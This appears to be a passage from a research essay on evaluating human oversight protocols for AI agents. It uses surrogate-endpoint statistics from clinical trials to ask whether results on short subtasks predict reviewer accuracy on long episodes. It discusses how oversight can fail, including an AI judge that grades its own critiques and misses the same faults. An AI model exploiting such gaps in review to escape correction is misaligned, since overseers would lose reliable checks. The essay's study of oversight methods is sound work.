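Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. In practice this sets two conditions. The surrogate has to carry some information about the outcome, and once the surrogate is known, the choice of treatment must add nothing. For oversight, the second condition is

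P(right about the episode | short-task result, protocol) = P(right about the episode | short-task result)

An invented example shows how a protocol can break it. Reviewers judge 100 episodes, both whole and from one cut piece, first unaided and then with AI critiques:

| | Right about both | Right about the piece only | Right about the whole only | Wrong about both | Episode-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
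| Unaided | 60 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0.78 |
| With critiques | 60 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0.71 |

Critiques raise accuracy on pieces from 65% to 75% but lower accuracy on whole episodes from 65% to 60%. Under either protocol, a reviewer who is right about the piece is usually right about the whole, but the chance is 92% without critiques and only 80% with them, so Prentice's condition fails. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of result the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

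Prentice also argued that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, short tasks might be good enough for choosing between two styles of critique but still mislead a team choosing between critiques and debate.

### Why the episode-level correlation is not enough

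One comparison of two treatments can't show how well the surrogate will predict the next comparison. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) therefore used many trials in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* to test whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome, and whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. They measured each relationship with an R², the share of variation in one quantity that the other predicts. In oversight research, the first relationship corresponds to episode-level correlation and the second to protocol-level agreement.

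Their data on advanced ovarian cancer came from only four trials, too few for the second question, so they split the two largest by treatment centre and got 50 units. The time until the disease progressed predicted survival well, with an R² of about 0.89 for patients and 0.94 for treatment effects. In a trial for an eye disease, they tested whether a patient's change in vision at six months could stand in for the change at a year. The R² was 0.48 for patients and 0.69 for treatment effects, and they judged both too low. This is discouraging for cut subtasks, because six-month vision is an earlier measurement of the same outcome.

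Breast cancer research has the clearest case of an early result that predicts how patients will fare but not how well a treatment will work in the long run. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse, progression or death of the other patients. But a treatment's effect on how many patients' tumours disappeared barely predicted its effect on those later events, with an R² of 0.03.

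One explanation is that some patients have milder disease, so they are more likely both to have their tumour disappear and to stay well, whatever the treatment. The same problem arises with episodes because some are easier to judge than others. Whether reviewers see a piece or the whole, they will tend to be right about easy episodes and wrong about hard ones. This produces a high correlation across episodes between accuracy on pieces and accuracy on the whole, even if a protocol's effect on pieces is unrelated to its effect on whole episodes.

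A high episode-level correlation is still useful for estimating one protocol's accuracy by two-phase sampling, because the team grades some whole episodes under that protocol. To choose between protocols on short tasks alone, the team needs evidence that, in earlier comparisons, the protocols that did better on short tasks also did better on long episodes.

### How many protocols it takes

The obvious check is to test several protocols on both kinds of work and correlate the results. The sample size is then the number of protocols, however many tasks each one gets. With 6 protocols, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.98, which is compatible with no relationship at all. With 20 protocols, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.92. (These figures use a standard approximation, and they are illustrations like the other calculations in this section.)

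Grading 50 separate long episodes for each of the 20 protocols, at 8 hours per episode, would take 8,000 expert hours. The protocols could instead share one set of 50 graded episodes, which would take 400 hours, but reviewers would still have to give 1,000 verdicts on whole episodes. It would also be hard to find 20 protocols that differ substantially, and testing ten versions of one critique prompt would mostly show that similar protocols get similar results.

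Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose each protocol has its own 50 episodes and 800 independent subtasks, with accuracy around 70%. The correlation that the team should expect to see depends on how much the protocols truly differ:

| Standard deviation of true accuracy across protocols | Expected if the true correlation is 1 | Expected if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.37 | 0.30 |
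| 6.5 points | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 10 points | 0.83 | 0.66 |

So if the protocols are nearly equally good, noise would make even perfect agreement look poor. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the same problem at software companies, which want to know whether a change that improves an offline test score will also improve results with real users. The remedy is to estimate the noise in each measurement and subtract it. But in simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected R² was still typically off by 0.17. With only twenty protocols, the estimate would be much rougher.

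The team could also overestimate how closely short-task and long-episode results agree. If it cuts its subtasks from the same episodes that reviewers judge whole, and those episodes happen to suit critiques, critiques will look too good on both measures. The team can avoid this by measuring short-task leads on one half of the episodes and long-episode leads on the other half, though this makes the estimates less precise.

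Even with a strong correlation, a small lead on short tasks may not hold on long episodes. Suppose true leads between pairs of protocols follow a normal distribution, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, on both short and long work. If the correlation between them is 0.8, a protocol with a true lead of 5 points on short tasks still has a 25% chance of being worse on long episodes. The lead has to be about 10 points to reduce that chance to 10%, compared with about 4 points if the correlation is 0.95 and about 22 if it is 0.5. A team could use such a threshold to adopt protocols whose short-task leads exceed it and keep its long episodes for closer comparisons.

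### Rankings that held while scores drifted

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides some evidence that comparisons between agents transfer better than scores. It tested whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks could predict its score and rank on all of them, using results from eight benchmarks and 33 *scaffolds* (the software around a model that manages its tools and memory).

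The selected tasks predicted agents' ranks well. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five tests, some of which used newer agents or unfamiliar scaffolds. Score predictions were much less reliable, with R² falling from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.54 in the hardest. Ndzomga recommends reporting ranks instead of scores and running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts have solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

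The figures are a little too favorable because they come from the best selection method for each benchmark, chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation was 0.85 to 0.91.

More importantly, the study concerns agents, not overseers, and its reduced benchmarks have fewer tasks, not shorter ones. The reduced set is also part of the full benchmark, which guarantees some agreement between their results, but there is no such guarantee for a half-hour subtask and an eight-hour episode. The recommended rule also works partly by dropping the hardest tasks, which do little to help rank the agents because most agents fail them. An oversight team can't so easily drop the faults that most reviewers miss, since those may be the ones it most needs to know about.

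Still, the result fits the earlier arithmetic on shared bias, and it gives a team some reason to expect short tasks to be better for ranking protocols than for estimating accuracy.

### A study that a few laboratories could afford

A direct test would have one group of reviewers judge whole episodes and another group judge the same episodes cut into subtasks, under several protocols. If the same people did both, they would already know the subtasks when they judged the whole episodes.

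One workable study would use 300 episodes, 100 each from software, data analysis and research writing. Within each field, a third would take an expert 4 hours to grade, a third 8 hours and a third 12 hours. Grading would take 2,400 hours for the full episodes and 450 hours for three half-hour pieces from each, about seven times the 400-hour budget. The same grades can be used for every protocol, but the reviewers' hours are extra and grow with each protocol added.

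The study should compare protocols whose relative performance might change with episode length. It could start with unaided review, critiques of one piece at a time, and critiques based on the whole trajectory. The team could add one protocol that it expects to do well on individual pieces but badly on whole episodes, such as a tool that confidently approves anything that looks fine locally. If the study doesn't detect that this protocol fails, agreement among the others shouldn't reassure anyone.

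Before anyone grades a whole episode from the longest group, the team registers which protocol it predicts will win in each field, by how much, and how much disagreement it will accept. It may use the 4-hour and 8-hour episodes to work out how leads on short tasks translate into leads on long episodes, but it has to predict the 12-hour results without seeing them, because a formula that works only at the lengths used to fit it is of little help in supervising a week of work. Peng and colleagues' horizon residual applies a similar test to agents.

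Suppose the team will accept a gap of up to 10 points between the predicted lead and the observed one. If on 20% of items exactly one of the two protocols is right, and the verdicts are independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points over all 300 episodes. The study would then have about an 84% chance of showing that the gap is within 10 points when the prediction is exactly right. For a single field, or for the longest episodes alone, the margin is about 10 points, so the team could detect a large failure there but not confirm success. Reusing the same episodes does no harm here, because luck that raises both leads cancels out of the gap.

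These margins assume that the team can predict a long-episode lead as precisely as it measures the short-task lead. Converting verdicts on parts into a verdict on the whole makes that precision harder to achieve. In the earlier 16-part example, changing the false-alarm rate on parts by one percentage point changes the approval rate for sound episodes by 7 or 8 points.

A 10-point tolerance is also too loose for a team that would switch protocols over a 5-point lead. Halving both the tolerance and the margin would take four times as many hours, or about 11,400.

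The case for short tasks would be strongest if the registered winners won in all three fields, the leads were within the tolerance, and the predictions were no worse for the 12-hour episodes than for the others. A team could then do most of its comparisons on subtasks, at least for protocols like the ones tested.

The strongest evidence for using long episodes would be a reversal in which critiques did clearly better on subtasks but clearly worse on full episodes, with both intervals excluding zero. Disagreement between subtask and episode results that grew steadily from 4 to 8 to 12 hours would be nearly as strong, even without a reversal. But five protocols make ten pairs, or thirty comparisons across the three fields, so one or two apparent reversals could be due to chance. The registered plan should name the few comparisons that will count, and the team should repeat any that give a surprising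 result on new episodes.

The results might well be mixed. If the best protocol also came first on short tasks, but with twice the lead it had in long episodes, a team could screen protocols on short tasks and use long episodes to measure the finalists. If short tasks predicted long-episode results for software but not for research writing, the team could split its budget by field. If the intervals were wide enough to include both good agreement and a reversed ranking, the study would be inconclusive, and the team shouldn't report it as support for short tasks.

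### Pooling results across laboratories

No single laboratory is likely to test 20 protocols on long episodes. Ten laboratories could do it together if each tried two new protocols, along with unaided review, on 50 episodes of its own. Fully grading those episodes would take each laboratory 400 expert hours.

Pooling assumes that short-task leads predict long-episode leads in the same way everywhere, and will do so for the next protocol too. Schultzberg considers this the strongest assumption in the method and gives an example of how it can fail. Within each of two groups of changes, the test score is unrelated to the real outcome, but one group has higher averages on both, so pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81.

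Differences between laboratories could easily produce the same illusion. A laboratory with easy episodes and skilled reviewers would score high on both short and long work, while another would score low on both. Their pooled scores would correlate even if neither laboratory could tell a good protocol from a bad one. Comparing each protocol with unaided review in the same laboratory removes that problem. Differences between kinds of protocol would remain, so the laboratories should decide in advance which protocols belong together. They should also publish long-episode results for protocols that did badly on short tasks, since leaving them out would distort the relationship.

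Applying even a good pooled result to a new protocol requires some faith. Buyse and Molenberghs's 2000 paper makes this point about new drugs. All 50 units in its ovarian cancer data compared the same two drug combinations, so they are better evidence about that comparison than about a different drug.

### Letting AI judges go first

An AI judge could grade all the long episodes, with experts grading only a sample. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a version of this on 4,961 chat prompts and five methods of generating answers. They used a small set of trusted grades to convert a cheap judge's scores into estimates of the trusted grades, then checked the conversion separately for each method. With trusted grades for 5% of the prompts, they ranked the methods correctly in 99% of pairwise comparisons.

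The separate checks mattered because the translation worked for four of the five but badly overrated the last, which the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful. Without the translation, the judge's 95% intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs. The trusted grades came from another model, GPT-5, and the material was single answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI judge can stand in for human experts on long trajectories.

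To compare protocols this way, a team has to assume that the judge's mistakes don't favour any of them. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the new version of a product. A real improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline of a quarter of a point. In an oversight study, the danger is greatest when the same model writes the critiques and grades the episodes. If it misses a fault in both roles, it will mark reviewers correct when they trusted its critique and missed the fault too.

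Expert checks on a few episodes would catch only large errors of this kind. Suppose experts fully grade 25 episodes, which takes 200 hours, and the AI judge changes whether a reviewer counts as right on 20% of them. The margin of error on the judge's bias is then about 18 points. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) discuss the related idea of using models in place of human participants. They conclude that nobody can verify the substitution for a truly new treatment, which is where it would save the most, and they recommend using models this way only alongside experiments on people.

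### Checking again after the switch

A surrogate that works now may stop working. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. In their review, Buyse and Saad suggest that such relationships may weaken as more effective treatments become available after progression. Short-task results could likewise become less predictive of long-episode results if new agents make fewer local mistakes, leaving reviewers mostly with planning errors.

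A team that has switched to short tasks may not notice if their results stop predicting long-episode results. If it runs long episodes only when the short-task result is close, it never learns whether large short-task leads still hold in long episodes. Schultzberg proposes testing a random selection of the clear winners in full as well. For a team that adopts ten protocols a year on short-task evidence, testing two of them against their predecessors on 50 shared long episodes each would take 800 expert hours.
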